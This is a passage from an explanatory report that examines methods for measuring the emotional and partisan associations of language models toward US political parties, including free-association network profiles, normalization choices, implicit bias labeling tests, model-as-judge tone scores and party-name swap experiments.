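The lexicon later grew to about 14,000 words. According to *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, each entry has ten scores of 0 or 1, with one for each emotion and one each for positive and negative. This version doesn't record the strength of an association, so a weakly angry word that passes the threshold counts the same as "rage". A word's entry also combines the emotions of all its senses. The "shout" in "give me a shout if you need any help" is friendly, but the same entry covers shouting at someone.

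One word can count for several emotions. "Cruelty", which the questionnaire gave as an example of a word strongly associated with disgust, could reasonably appear under anger, fear and sadness too. If many links lead from one party to words like this, several negative emotions will be associated more with that party at the same time. Similar results for anger, disgust, fear and sadness are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence. The overlap also makes it harder to tell anger from fear.

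### From activation levels to an emotional profile

Words with many links tend to collect a lot of activation from any prime. In the five-word network, "politics" ends up with about 40 units from either party. To correct for this, Abramski and colleagues put the activation levels in a table with one row for each word and one column for each prime. They divide each number by the total of its column, then divide each result by the total of its row. Dividing by totals is called L1 normalization, and the party results depend on this choice.

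In the five-word example, both columns add up to 100, so the first division only changes the units. The second division turns each row into shares. "Anger" has 2.68 units from "democrat" and 15.18 from "republican", so its shares are 0.15 and 0.85. The shares are 1 and 0 for "hope", and 0.48 and 0.52 for "politics".

The researchers then subtract the Republican share from the Democratic share, word by word:

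difference for a word = normalized level from "democrat" − normalized level from "republican".

The difference is −0.70 for "anger", +1.00 for "hope" and −0.04 for "politics". A positive number means the word is tied more strongly to Democrats. The correction works well for "politics", but because only the shares count, a remote word that receives 0.002 units from one party and 0.001 from the other gets a larger difference than "politics" does. Many of the nearly 1,000 targets for an emotion could be remote words like this.

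Abramski and colleagues use the Wilcoxon test for paired samples to combine the differences for an emotion into one number. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. Suppose an emotion had only four target words, with differences of −0.7, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.1. Their ranks are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The only positive difference has a rank of 2, whereas the positive ranks would total 5 if the split were even. Dividing the shortfall of 3 by its standard deviation, 2.74, gives a *Z* score of −1.10, and dividing that by the square root of the number of words gives an effect size of −0.55. The negative sign means the emotion is more strongly associated with Republicans. The effect sizes for the eight emotions make up the emotional profile.

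The largest possible effect size on this scale is about 0.87, not 1. With 1,000 target words, an effect size as small as 0.06 is statistically significant by the usual standard, so a statistically significant lean can still be small. The test also treats the target words as independent, but they aren't, because neighboring words receive activation through many of the same links.

### Checking the method against reaction times

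A simulation of priming should at least predict how people respond to primes. To check this, Abramski and colleagues used an experiment in which people saw a prime and then decided as fast as they could whether the next string of letters was a real word. They took 50 target words, each with a related and an unrelated prime, such as "reef" and "snob" for "coral", and simulated all 100 pairs in each of the four networks.

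Targets had more activation after related primes than after unrelated ones, and higher activation was associated with faster reactions. The correlations between activation and reaction time were −0.63 for the human network, −0.62 for Mistral, −0.61 for Llama3 and −0.66 for Haiku. The effect size for related versus unrelated primes was 0.87 in the human network, the maximum for 50 pairs, because every target received more activation from its related prime. The effect sizes in the three models' networks were very close to this maximum.

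The test was probably easy, however. In the paper's preprint, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) rank all 50 targets by how much faster people responded after the related prime. Even the lowest-ranked target has a clear advantage, so the team seems to have picked pairs with strong priming. Siew ran a similar check with 100 targets chosen at random from the same experiment and found correlations of only about −0.25 to −0.27. She used a smaller human network with unweighted links, so the choice of words may not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains a good part of it.

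The check shows that the networks capture whether words are related, but not that they capture feelings about political parties. A network can link "coral" to "reef" and still link "republican" to the wrong emotions. None of the 50 targets or their primes is a party name, and the closest to American politics is "communism", with the prime "fascism". "Anxiety" appears only as the unrelated prime for "goo".

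The four networks also do about equally well on reaction times, but their party profiles conflict. Anger is more strongly associated with Republicans in the human network and with Democrats in Llama3's. We therefore can't use this check to determine which network, if any, is a good measure of feelings toward the parties.

Tests of gender stereotypes provide somewhat closer evidence. In the preprint, Abramski and colleagues activated five pairs of primes, such as "woman" and "man", and looked at 50 adjectives from a study of gendered language in job advertisements. In all four networks, adjectives such as "gentle" leaned toward the female words and adjectives such as "dominant" toward the male words, although the effect sizes ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. The method can therefore detect a familiar stereotype when the target words are chosen for the purpose. Abramski and colleagues also cite earlier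 research in which people's free associations correlated with stable implicit attitudes.

Neither result settles whether computed profiles reflect how people feel about the parties. Researchers could check this directly by asking the same people for free associations and for ratings of how each party makes them feel, then testing whether the profile computed from a group's associations predicts that group's ratings. The evidence would be stronger if the profiles also distinguished groups of Democrats from groups of Republicans.

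### Two other tests of association

Researchers measured associations in language models long before anyone built these networks. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the best-known method, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in 2017. It uses word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words. Each list defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and words used in similar ways have arrows that point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure how closely two arrows align with cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

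WEAT copies the logic of the Implicit Association Test. A researcher might take one set of words for women and another for men, and calculate whether each word is on average closer to words about family or to words about careers. The score compares the averages for the two sets. To study the parties, the researcher could use Democratic and Republican words in place of the words for women and men, and words about joy and anger in place of those about family and careers.

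This is quick and needs no prompts, but it suits older models better, because they gave each word one fixed embedding. In a modern language model, the embedding of "republican" changes with the sentence around it, and Abramski and colleagues warn that converting such embeddings into fixed ones can distort the similarities. Companies also keep many models' embeddings private. People have no embeddings, so researchers have had to compare WEAT scores with human reaction times, which are a different kind of measurement.

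Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, which a journal published in revised form in 2025, avoid embeddings altogether. They give the model a list of words in random order and ask it to write one of two labels after each. In their gender example, the labels are "Julia" and "Ben" and the list mixes words about weddings with words about offices. A party version with words for joy and anger would have the score

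share of the words labeled "Democrat" that are joy words + share of the words labeled "Republican" that are anger words − 1.

Suppose the list had eight joy words and eight anger words, and the model labeled six joy words and two anger words "Democrat" and the rest "Republican". The score would be 6/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no association, 1 means a complete association of Democrats with joy and Republicans with anger, and −1 means the reverse.

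Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19 of them. In one reply, GPT-4 labeled all eight positive words "white" and all eight negative words "black", although it had shown little or no bias on standard tests. Scores on the word test correlated with embedding-based measures, but predicted the models' choices in practical tasks better than those measures did. One such task was recommending which of two people should apply for which job. The tasks were designed to match the stereotypes in the word test, so the result may not apply to political writing.

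Newer models can show the same pattern. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the method to seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender".

For a company that wants to compare two versions of its model, the labeling test is probably the better tool. It takes a few dozen prompts, while the network takes more than a million, and some evidence connects the test to behavior. But because the test forces a choice, a model with a very slight preference for one label may give that label every time, and its score would look extreme. People also don't usually take the test in this form, and Abramski and colleagues note that Bai's team cautioned against comparing the labeling test's scores directly with human results on the Implicit Association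 Test.

The network method takes much more work, and its link to behavior is less certain. But it applies the same calculation to the replies of people and models, so their emotional profiles can be compared directly. Researchers can also see which words connect "republican" to "anger" in the network.

Many current models can reason at length before they answer either kind of prompt. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) ran the labeling test with and without such reasoning and found that it reduced the bias in some cases. A model that reasons about "republican" before answering no longer gives the first words that come up, so a study of free associations should turn reasoning off where possible and report the setting either way.

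## What the profiles show and how far they hold

Abramski and colleagues computed an emotional profile for each of the four networks. For five of the eight emotions, the table shows which party has the stronger link.

| Emotion | People | Mistral | Llama3 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Republicans | Republicans | Democrats | No significant difference |
| Disgust | Republicans | Republicans | Democrats | No significant difference |
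| Fear | Republicans | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans |
| Sadness | Republicans | Republicans | Democrats | No significant difference |
| Trust | Democrats | Republicans | Republicans | Republicans |

People also tie joy more to Democrats, while Mistral and Llama3 tie it more to Republicans. People and Llama3 lean in opposite directions on anticipation and surprise too, so Llama3's profile is the reverse of the human one on all eight emotions. Mistral leans toward Republicans on all eight, though some of its differences are not statistically significant. The human network has the most lopsided profile, mainly because it links negative emotions strongly to Republicans.

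Llama3 differs from people on all eight emotions, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent reversals would be. Many words for anger also count as words for fear, disgust or sadness, so these emotions tend to be associated with the same party. If each emotion were an independent coin toss, two profiles would disagree on all eight by chance once in 256 times. If the four negative emotions always moved together, and the other four did too, that chance would be one in four.

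### Have newer models been measured?

The profiles describe models from 2024 or slightly earlier. Rodriguez and colleagues identify the Mistral model as the 2023 first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also indicate that the Mistral and Llama3 replies came from quantized copies, which store a model's parameters less precisely to save memory.

Nobody appears to have published emotional profiles of the parties for newer models. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2026) reused the Mistral and Llama3 replies but studied only gender. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) used all three models' replies, also to study gender.

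Other studies have examined politics in more models, but with different methods. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) collected 5,280 responses from six leading models of the time and classified more than 91% of each model's responses as showing partisan bias. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *The Hidden Bias*, studied explicit and implicit political stereotypes in eight models. Neither study gives an emotional profile to compare with the table.

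Newer models could easily have different profiles. Abramski and colleagues cite their earlier finding that newer versions of GPT had progressively less negative associations with science and mathematics.

### Two norms, two results

The results in the table depend on the L1 norm, which divides by totals. The other common choice, the L2 norm, divides by the square root of the sum of the squares. The two norms gave similar patterns when Abramski and colleagues studied gender, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, but different patterns for the parties. Under L2, all eight emotions within each network leaned toward one party. In the human network they leaned toward the Republicans, so joy and trust changed sides. The finding that only people tie trust more to Democrats therefore depends on the choice of norm.

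Abramski and colleagues say only that the location of words in the network may make the norms disagree. The arithmetic gives a fuller explanation.

The software's manual, *Simulating Spreading Activation in a Network* (Siew, 2026), gives a default loss of zero at each step, so the simulation spreads activation without losing any. The final levels therefore add up to the same total for either prime. L1 divides by this total, which scales both primes equally, so a word leans toward Democrats under L1 exactly when it receives more activation from "democrat" than from "republican".

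L2 scales the primes differently, because squaring gives extra weight to large numbers. If most of the activation from one prime ends up on a few words, its sum of squares is larger, and L2 divides all its levels by a larger number. This made-up example has five words and 100 units of activation from each prime:

| Word | Units from "democrat" | Units from "republican" | L1, "democrat" | L1, "republican" | L2, "democrat" | L2, "republican" |
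|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| politics | 80 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.992 | 0.943 |
| joy | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.062 | 0.079 |
| vote | 5 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.236 |
| law | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.062 | 0.157 |
| tax | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.062 | 0.157 |

"Joy" receives 5 units from each party's name, so L1 gives a tie. Under L2, the divisors are √6,500 = 80.6 for "democrat" and √4,050 = 63.6 for "republican", so "joy" scores 0.062 and 0.079, which counts as a lean toward Republicans. The scores differ only because more of the activation from "democrat" ended up on "politics".

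If *a* is a word's activation from "democrat", *b* is its activation from "republican", and *D* and *R* are the two L2 divisors, the word leans toward Democrats

- under L1 if *a*/*b* > 1;
- under L2 if *a*/*b* > *D*/*R*.

In the example, *D*/*R* is 1.27, so under L2 a word needs about 27% more activation from "democrat" than from "republican" to count as leaning Democratic.

The whole disagreement comes from dividing by columns. The Wilcoxon test uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, and these are the same under L1 and L2 row division. Dividing both numbers in a row by the same positive number never changes the sign of their difference. It can change how the differences rank by size, but with only two primes, L1 and L2 row division put them in the same order, because under both norms a word's difference grows as the ratio between its two numbers moves away from 1.

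Since joy and trust moved from Democrats to Republicans under L2, activation in the human network must be more concentrated when it starts from "democrat" than from "republican". That could happen for reasons unrelated to emotion, for example if volunteers gave more similar replies to "democrat" than to "republican".

By the end of the simulation, activation from both primes has spread through much of the same network, so many words probably hold similar amounts from each. A small difference in concentration could therefore change which prime contributes more to many words. Words chosen for a strong gender stereotype are less likely to be so evenly balanced, which may explain why the gender results were similar under both norms.

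### L1 reduces the problem but does not remove it

Under L1, the total extra activation toward each party must be equal, even if more words lean toward one party than the other. In the example, "politics" gets 20 more units from "democrat" than from "republican", so the other words together must get 20 fewer. Three of them lean toward Republicans and one is tied.

The Wilcoxon test compares words rather than units. After the row division, the differences are +0.14 for "politics", 0 for "joy", −0.50 for "vote" and −0.33 for "law" and "tax". The result leans toward Republicans even though both primes had 100 units. A party whose activation is concentrated on a few words will therefore tend to score lower than the other party on most other words, whether or not they are emotional.

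This might be why Mistral associates all eight emotions with Republicans. It could also exaggerate the human network's links between Republicans and negative emotions, since activation from "democrat" is more concentrated there. The published profiles cover only emotional words, so they can't show how large either effect is.

### Choosing a norm by its result

Abramski and colleagues chose L1 because its result fits Plutchik's theory better. They expected opposed emotions to attach to opposite parties. Under L1, people tied joy to Democrats and sadness to Republicans, but under L2 they tied both emotions to Republicans, which Abramski and colleagues found odd. They argue that this case shows why researchers need relevant theory to choose a method's settings.

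This has some merit, because scientists often calibrate an instrument on a case they understand before they use it on one they don't. Abramski and colleagues give the human profile as their example, so they did not simply pick the norm that produced the most interesting results for the models.

But they chose L1 because it puts joy and sadness on opposite sides, so they can't also treat that pattern as a discovery about people. Their criterion also counts against some of the L1 results. Under L1, Mistral associates both joy and sadness with Republicans, the same odd result that led them to reject L2. People also associate both anger and fear with Republicans under L1, although those emotions are opposites in Plutchik's theory.

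The expectation is also doubtful for a mixed group of people. A Republican who replies "proud" and a Democrat who replies "scary" both strengthen the links between "republican" and emotions. One party could be linked to both more joy and more sadness just because people talk about it more heatedly.

L1 is still the better choice, for a reason that doesn't depend on the results. Both primes start with the same amount of activation, and L1 keeps their totals equal. However, the order of the emotions within a network is more trustworthy than the direction of each one. A difference in concentration pushes every emotion toward the same party, so it should affect the gap between joy and sadness less than it affects either emotion alone.

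### One pair of ambiguous words

Abramski and colleagues used one pair of primes for the parties and five pairs for gender. Their gender results show why relying on one pair is risky. "Masculine" had strong links to many of the stereotypically male adjectives, but "father" seemed to have only weak links to many of them. A study that used only "mother" and "father" might have found a much weaker male stereotype.

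The choice of target words can matter as much. In their 2026 follow-up, Abramski and colleagues tested 172 words on four gender-related topics. In a Llama3 network built from dictionary-style definitions, the male-related words on traits and on art and science followed the stereotype, while those on professions and on home and career went against it. The researchers describe stereotypes in the models as random and unstable, and the models' emotional associations with parties may be no more stable.

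Both party names also have other meanings, with emotional associations of their own. A republican can be an opponent of monarchy or, in Northern Ireland, a supporter of a united Ireland, and the word can bring to mind the Irish Republican Army and its bombings. A democrat can be anyone who believes in democracy, which most people consider good.

These other meanings would push the human profile in the direction that Abramski and colleagues found, with anger and fear closer to "republican" and trust closer to "democrat". They are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since an American is much more likely to think of the party, but nobody has shown how much they contribute. Abramski and colleagues published diagrams of the paths that connect a prime to a target word for gender, but not for the parties. A diagram from "republican" to "fear" would show whether the path goes through "Trump" or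 through "Ireland".

### Overlapping and faulty emotion lists

The emotion lists overlap. In Mohammad and Turney's data, workers associated about 64% of the terms with at least one emotion. The percentages for the eight emotions add up to 136%, so emotional terms had an average of 2.1 emotions each. The average is still 1.6 without the weak associations.

Some entries are also questionable. In *Hell Hath No Fury?*, Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021) found that the lexicon lists "abundance" under disgust as well as joy, trust and anticipation. "Console" appears under sadness because people console someone who is sad, but a console can also be a small table. They estimate that ambiguity between parts of speech affects about a third of the emotional entries, that around 10% have labels that fit only in certain contexts, and that around 5% reflect simple errors or biases.

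A few of the faulty labels concern politically charged subjects. The lexicon lists "lesbian" under disgust and sadness and "mosque" under anger. A model might link "democrat" to "lesbian" because the party supports gay rights. Its measured disgust and sadness toward Democrats would then rise, even if every text it learned from was friendly to both Democrats and lesbians. This could contribute to Llama3's profile, but it can't fully explain the differences between networks, because Abramski and colleagues used the same lexicon for all four.

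### Thirty-two tests

Testing eight emotions in four networks requires 32 significance tests. If no emotion leaned toward either party, about 1.6 tests would still be significant at the usual 5% level. Abramski and colleagues do not describe a correction for this.

A more serious problem is that the words in each test are not independent. If activation reaches them in clusters, 1,000 words may carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. The smallest significant effect size would then be about 0.20 rather than 0.06. Nobody knows the equivalent number of independent words for these networks, so the small differences in Mistral and Haiku are the hardest to interpret. The large differences in the human network are more likely to remain significant under a stricter test, although they would still depend on the norm and on the choice of words.

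### Is Haiku neutral or just short of data?

Abramski and colleagues describe Haiku as the most politically neutral of the four. Among the negative emotions, only fear shows a significant difference. But Haiku's network has only about a fifth as many links as the human one. In Abramski and colleagues' unfiltered networks, Haiku's has about 7 links per cue, compared with 101 in the human network.

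A few replies may therefore determine where the activation goes first. If Haiku answered both party names with "politics", "party" and "election", activation would spread from both primes along nearly the same routes. Haiku's profile could then look balanced even if its writing about the parties was not.

Collecting the replies again at a higher temperature might not help much. Rodriguez and colleagues found that people gave an average of 38.4 different first replies to a cue, while Qwen2.5 gave 1.4 at a temperature of 1 and 2.6 at a temperature of 2. They did not test Haiku, but it gave few different replies, which suggests that it behaves more like Qwen2.5 than like people.

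Haiku's network does contain useful information. It did as well as the others in the check against reaction times. In the data set's own validation, its effect size for female stereotypes was close to the human one (0.67 against 0.69), though its effect size for male stereotypes was lower (0.41 against 0.70). Guilbeault and Desikan found that people and all the models tended to reply to abstract cues with words more associated with men. A pattern across thousands of cues can show up even when each cue has few replies, but the party profile starts from only two cues.

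Sparse data can also make a profile look more lopsided than it should. The Wilcoxon test ignores the absolute size of the differences. If one link carries slightly more activation from "republican" into a part of the network full of fear words, many of those words will lean slightly the same way, and together they can produce a large effect size. Haiku's one significant negative emotion, fear, could therefore depend on very few links. Without the replies behind it, we can't treat Haiku's profile as evidence that the model is evenhanded or that it isn't.

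### Why might the models differ from people?

Abramski and colleagues suggest that the models' training text may represent cultures differently from the human sample. This is plausible, but what we know about the politics of training text doesn't predict these profiles very well. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the data sets they examined. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes a study by Röttger and colleagues in which models' writing about debated issues aligned closely with Democrats.

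If emotions followed political positions, the models would tie anger and fear to Republicans and trust to Democrats. Mistral does tie anger and fear to Republicans, but Llama3 does not, and none of the models ties trust to Democrats. Training text could still be the cause, because a left-leaning document can express a lot of anger at Democrats. But that explanation is too general to show why two models that presumably learned from much of the same public web text have such different profiles.

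Fine-tuning is another possible cause. Abramski and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected some biases about religion and sexual orientation. Mistral and Llama3 had more positive associations with "muslim" than with "christian", the reverse of the human pattern. Llama3 also had more positive associations with "gay" and "lesbian" than with "bisexual".

For the parties, the same explanation would require that developers made the models friendlier to Republicans, on purpose or as a side effect. That would fit the results on trust and all of Llama3's profile, but not Mistral's links between Republicans and negative emotions. There is no direct evidence for it, and Ceron and colleagues found that later training did not change the direction of OLMo 3's policy positions.

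Abramski and colleagues also mention that models may be limited in how they express emotion. That doesn't easily explain Llama3's profile, which reverses the human one in every category, because a poor grasp of emotion should make a profile flat or erratic. Abramski and colleagues also note that models' political preferences change with the prompt and the persona they adopt. This deserves more attention because all the replies came from a single prompt. The results depend heavily on the norm and on two ambiguous words, so the method itself may account for some of the differences. Researchers should check that before looking for causes in training.

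### Reruns that would settle the doubts

Researchers could resolve most of these doubts with fairly simple reruns.

| Doubt | Rerun | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated activation distorts the profile | Repeat the calculation for unemotional words with similar numbers of links | If they lean as far as the emotional words, the lean has nothing to do with emotion |
| The number of steps is arbitrary | Stop the simulation after several different numbers of steps | A reliable profile keeps its directions across a reasonable range |
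| "Republican" and "democrat" have other meanings | Give Americans and models the cues "Republican Party" and "Democratic Party" | If fear moves away from Republicans, the other meanings were partly responsible |
| There is only one pair of primes | Add pairs such as "conservative" and "liberal" | Agreement would suggest that the result doesn't depend on two particular words |
| The emotion lists overlap and contain errors | Use the corrected lexicon from Zad and colleagues, and only words with a single emotion | If anger and fear now differ, overlap had hidden the difference |
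| The significance tests assume independent words | Replace the party names with hundreds of other pairs of similarly common, related words | The party result should be larger than nearly all the others |
| Haiku's network has too few links | Randomly remove human replies until the human network is as sparse as Haiku's | If the human profile becomes flat too, Haiku's says little about neutrality |
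| Fine-tuning may have changed the profile | Compare each model with its version from before fine-tuning | A reversal between the two versions would point to fine-tuning |
| The prompt or temperature may matter | Collect new replies with several prompts and temperatures | Directions that change from run to run are not a stable property of the model |

Researchers would do best to start with the unemotional words, because this would test the concentration problem directly and need no new replies. They could also vary the number of steps, replace the emotion lists, try other pairs of primes and thin the human network using the existing data.

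The number of steps needs a separate check because it depends on each network's diameter. *From Random Graph to Small World by Wandering* (2008) explains that an endless random walk keeps no information about its starting word. A network whose simulation gets closer to that limit will therefore show smaller differences between the parties.

The remaining reruns need new replies. Mistral and Llama3 suit the test of fine-tuning because their developers have published versions that predate fine-tuning, though these versions may need several examples in the prompt to do the task properly. For a newer model, researchers could start with the two party names and the words closest to them, and collect a full set of replies only if the directions stay the same across prompts.

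## Measuring emotion in what models write about the parties

Even a reliable emotional profile describes only the words a model links to a party, whereas users read whole answers. To test whether full text is slanted, researchers have to collect it, label its tone and choose something to compare it with.

### Tweets by 36 models

He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, had 36 language models write tweets about aspects of COVID-19 and abortion, such as mask mandates and fetal rights. They compared these tweets with real ones by liberals and conservatives, whose politics they inferred from the news outlets each person shared. Each model wrote 2,000 tweets per topic, using prompts drawn at random from ten wordings.

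A classifier, SpanEmo, scored every tweet for 11 emotions: Plutchik's eight plus love, optimism and pessimism. A second classifier scored moral sentiments such as care, loyalty and respect for authority. The researchers then measured how closely a model's mix of emotions matched a group's mix, which they call affective alignment:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − JSD(*D*ₘ(*t*), *D*ₕ(*t*))]

Here *D*ₘ(*t*) is the distribution of emotions in the model's tweets on topic *t*, *D*ₕ(*t*) is the distribution in the people's tweets, and the sum covers all *n* topics. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compute it for two distributions *P* and *Q*, one first averages them to get *M*, and then

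JSD(*P*, *Q*) = √[½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)].

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose people's tweets on a topic are half anger and half optimism, and a model's are 10% anger and 90% optimism. The distance is 0.38, so the alignment is 0.62. A model with 90% anger and 10% optimism would also score 0.62. The score therefore shows how far a model is from a group, but not whether it is too angry or too cheerful. (He and colleagues also adjust the distributions so that mistaking joy for love costs less than mistaking joy for anger.)

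The benchmark was the alignment between liberals and conservatives. Nearly every model was further from both groups than the two groups were from each other. On COVID-19, all the models were closer to liberals. On abortion, the difference in their closeness to the two sides was not statistically significant.

The team also told models to write from a liberal or a conservative viewpoint. On COVID-19, 8 of the 12 models that were fine-tuned to follow instructions came closer to the group they were imitating. Either instruction tended to bring the models closer to both groups, and the conservative instruction had the larger effect. All 12 remained closer to liberals than to conservatives, even when writing as conservatives.

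The distributions for mask mandates help explain this. By default, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote with much less anger and disgust and much more optimism than people on either side. Writing as conservatives made them more negative, and so closer to the real tweets from both sides. Much of the measured misalignment therefore reflects a cheerful tone rather than partisanship, and a company may well want that tone in an assistant.

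SpanEmo, the emotion classifier, is a weak point. On a standard set of tweets, its F1 score was 0.713, where 1 would mean no missed emotions and no false alarms. These errors matter less, He and colleagues argue, because the same classifier read both the models' tweets and people's. That argument holds only if SpanEmo makes the same errors on both, and it was trained on people's tweets. Another limitation is that the study measured emotion about issues, not about the parties.

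*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) later found a similar link in posts by language-model agents. Conservative posts expressed more anger and disgust than liberal posts, which expressed more joy. These are emotions that models attribute to a party's likely supporters, not emotions toward the party.

### Text about politicians, and who labels it

Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) came closer to measuring feelings toward the parties. He had models write about each of 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, governors and journalists, and used GPT-4o mini to label each text as negative, neutral or positive toward its subject. Chatbot models tended to write more positively about figures on the left. Base models, which have had no fine-tuning, leaned the same way but much less.

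GPT-4o mini may itself be politically slanted. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians from many countries into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models, including GPT-4o mini, to label the sentiment toward the person named. The labels should not have depended on the name, but for every model they did. The models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left and center, and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. This bias was stronger in larger models.

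So if a model wrote equally warm paragraphs about a Democrat and a Republican, GPT-4o mini might still label the one about the Democrat as warmer. Some of the asymmetry Rozado found could come from the labeling, and his published averages can't show how much.

Another of his measures, which doesn't need a model as judge, counts two-word phrases that one party's members of Congress use much more than the other's, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "tax increases" for Republicans. All the chatbot models used language closer to that of Democrats. When applied to 48 news outlets, the same count correlated at 0.80 with ratings of their political bias. This makes a left lean in the models' text more credible, but the phrases are weak evidence of emotion, because "gun violence" can appear in a furious speech or a dry summary.

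### Paired topics and 38 techniques

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a larger test of tone in May 2026. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced Polarized Contrastive Pairs, a set of 50 left-coded topics matched with right-coded ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, socialism with capitalism, and Planned Parenthood with the NRA. They asked each model to describe both topics in a pair as good, bad, right and wrong, using five prompt wordings for each description. That makes 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of answers per model.

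GPT-5.5, acting as judge, compared the two answers in each pair using a list of 38 rhetorical techniques in seven categories, and rated the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The average rating is the model's Sentiment Consistency score, where higher is better. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 39.3% and GPT-5.5 38.0%. The team also used the techniques to train a model to treat both sides more alike.

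Three of the 38 techniques directly concern emotional language, and all three belong to the category of linguistic manipulation:

- connotative charge, such as writing "the regime" instead of "the government";
- euphemism and dysphemism, which means soft words for one side's actions and harsh words for the other's;
- emotional conjugation, as in "She evolved her position; he flip-flopped".

Most of the others concern things like missing context, selective sources and extra caveats. Because the judge gives each pair one overall rating, a score of 38.0% could reflect a lot of emotional language or none. The score also doesn't show which side the model favored. None of the 50 pairs compares the two parties themselves, although several pair politicians, such as Bernie Sanders with Donald Trump.

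Some pairs also differ in much more than politics. A fair writer would treat Karl Marx and Adam Smith differently, and probably systemic racism and rugged individualism too. Running the same judge on nonpolitical pairs, such as tea and coffee, would show how high scores can get without any partisan difference.

### How far to trust a model as judge

Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other judges. This table gives the Sentiment Consistency of six models under each judge, in percent.

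| Model judged | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 37.9 | 44.4 | 36.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 33.1 | 44.8 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 26.8 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 28.7 | 37.5 | 29.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1 | 26.9 | 34.6 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 24.1 |

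The paper's own specially trained model comes first under every judge, but the order of these six models changes with the judge, although the paper describes the ranking as preserved. GPT-5.5 is third among the six when it is the judge and last when Gemini is, while Grok 4.3 moves from last to third. Gemini and Claude each rank their own answers first among the six, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek do not, so self-preference doesn't fully explain the differences between judges. A gap of two or three points between models, like the one between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in the main results, means very little.

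The wording of the prompt matters even more. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% when asked to "Argue that" the topic is good or bad, and 18.0% when the prompt began "Tell me how", so its first place in the main results depends on the mix of prompts.

Model judges sometimes agree well. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate the partisanship of television episodes, then repeated the ratings with four other models on 10,000 episodes. The score distributions were very similar, and the study's conclusions did not change. But models trained on similar text may share a slant, and so could agree with each other and still be wrong. Only a comparison with human readers from both parties can detect this.

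### Swapping the party's name

A simpler way to isolate the effect of a party is to keep everything else in the prompt the same. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, did this with real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments: 2,701, 10,584 and 2,480 of them. They told models to vote for or against each motion, first with no party named and then with the motion attributed to each party in turn. Their Entity Bias Index for party *x* is

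EBI(*x*) = (100/*n*) Σ [*R*(*x*, *i*) − *R*(none, *i*)],

where *R* is 1 for a vote in favor of motion *i* and 0 for a vote against. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named and 550 of the same motions when they seem to come from party *x*, the index is −5.

Right-wing and far-right parties had the most consistently negative scores, especially with Llama 3 8B and the GPT models. Positive scores were weaker and followed ideology less closely. Llama 2 7B, for instance, became more supportive when given any Spanish party's name. Mistral 7B showed little negative bias in the Dutch and Spanish tests, but a strong bias against nearly all the Norwegian parties.

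The design is clean because only the name changes and the motion stays the same. But the index is a net figure, so if a name turns 100 votes from against to for and another 100 from for to against, the index is 0. The models were small or old by 2026. A vote also has no emotional tone, and a bias against the Dutch PVV or Spain's Vox doesn't imply a bias against American Republicans.

*Beyond Western Politics* did test the American parties. It gave models pairs of sentences that differed only in the leader or party named and asked which was more logically plausible. Half of the 880 prompts used ordinary descriptions, such as "administrative prowess" or "rampant corruption", and half used extreme ones, such as rigging a national election. The study changed the order of the names and asked each question three times. Testing six models on the 880 prompts gave 5,280 results.

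The models attached positive descriptions to Democrats 600 times and to Republicans 48 times. They attached negative descriptions to Democrats 43 times and to Republicans 580 times. Random choices would have produced roughly equal counts, so this is strong evidence of a consistent preference.

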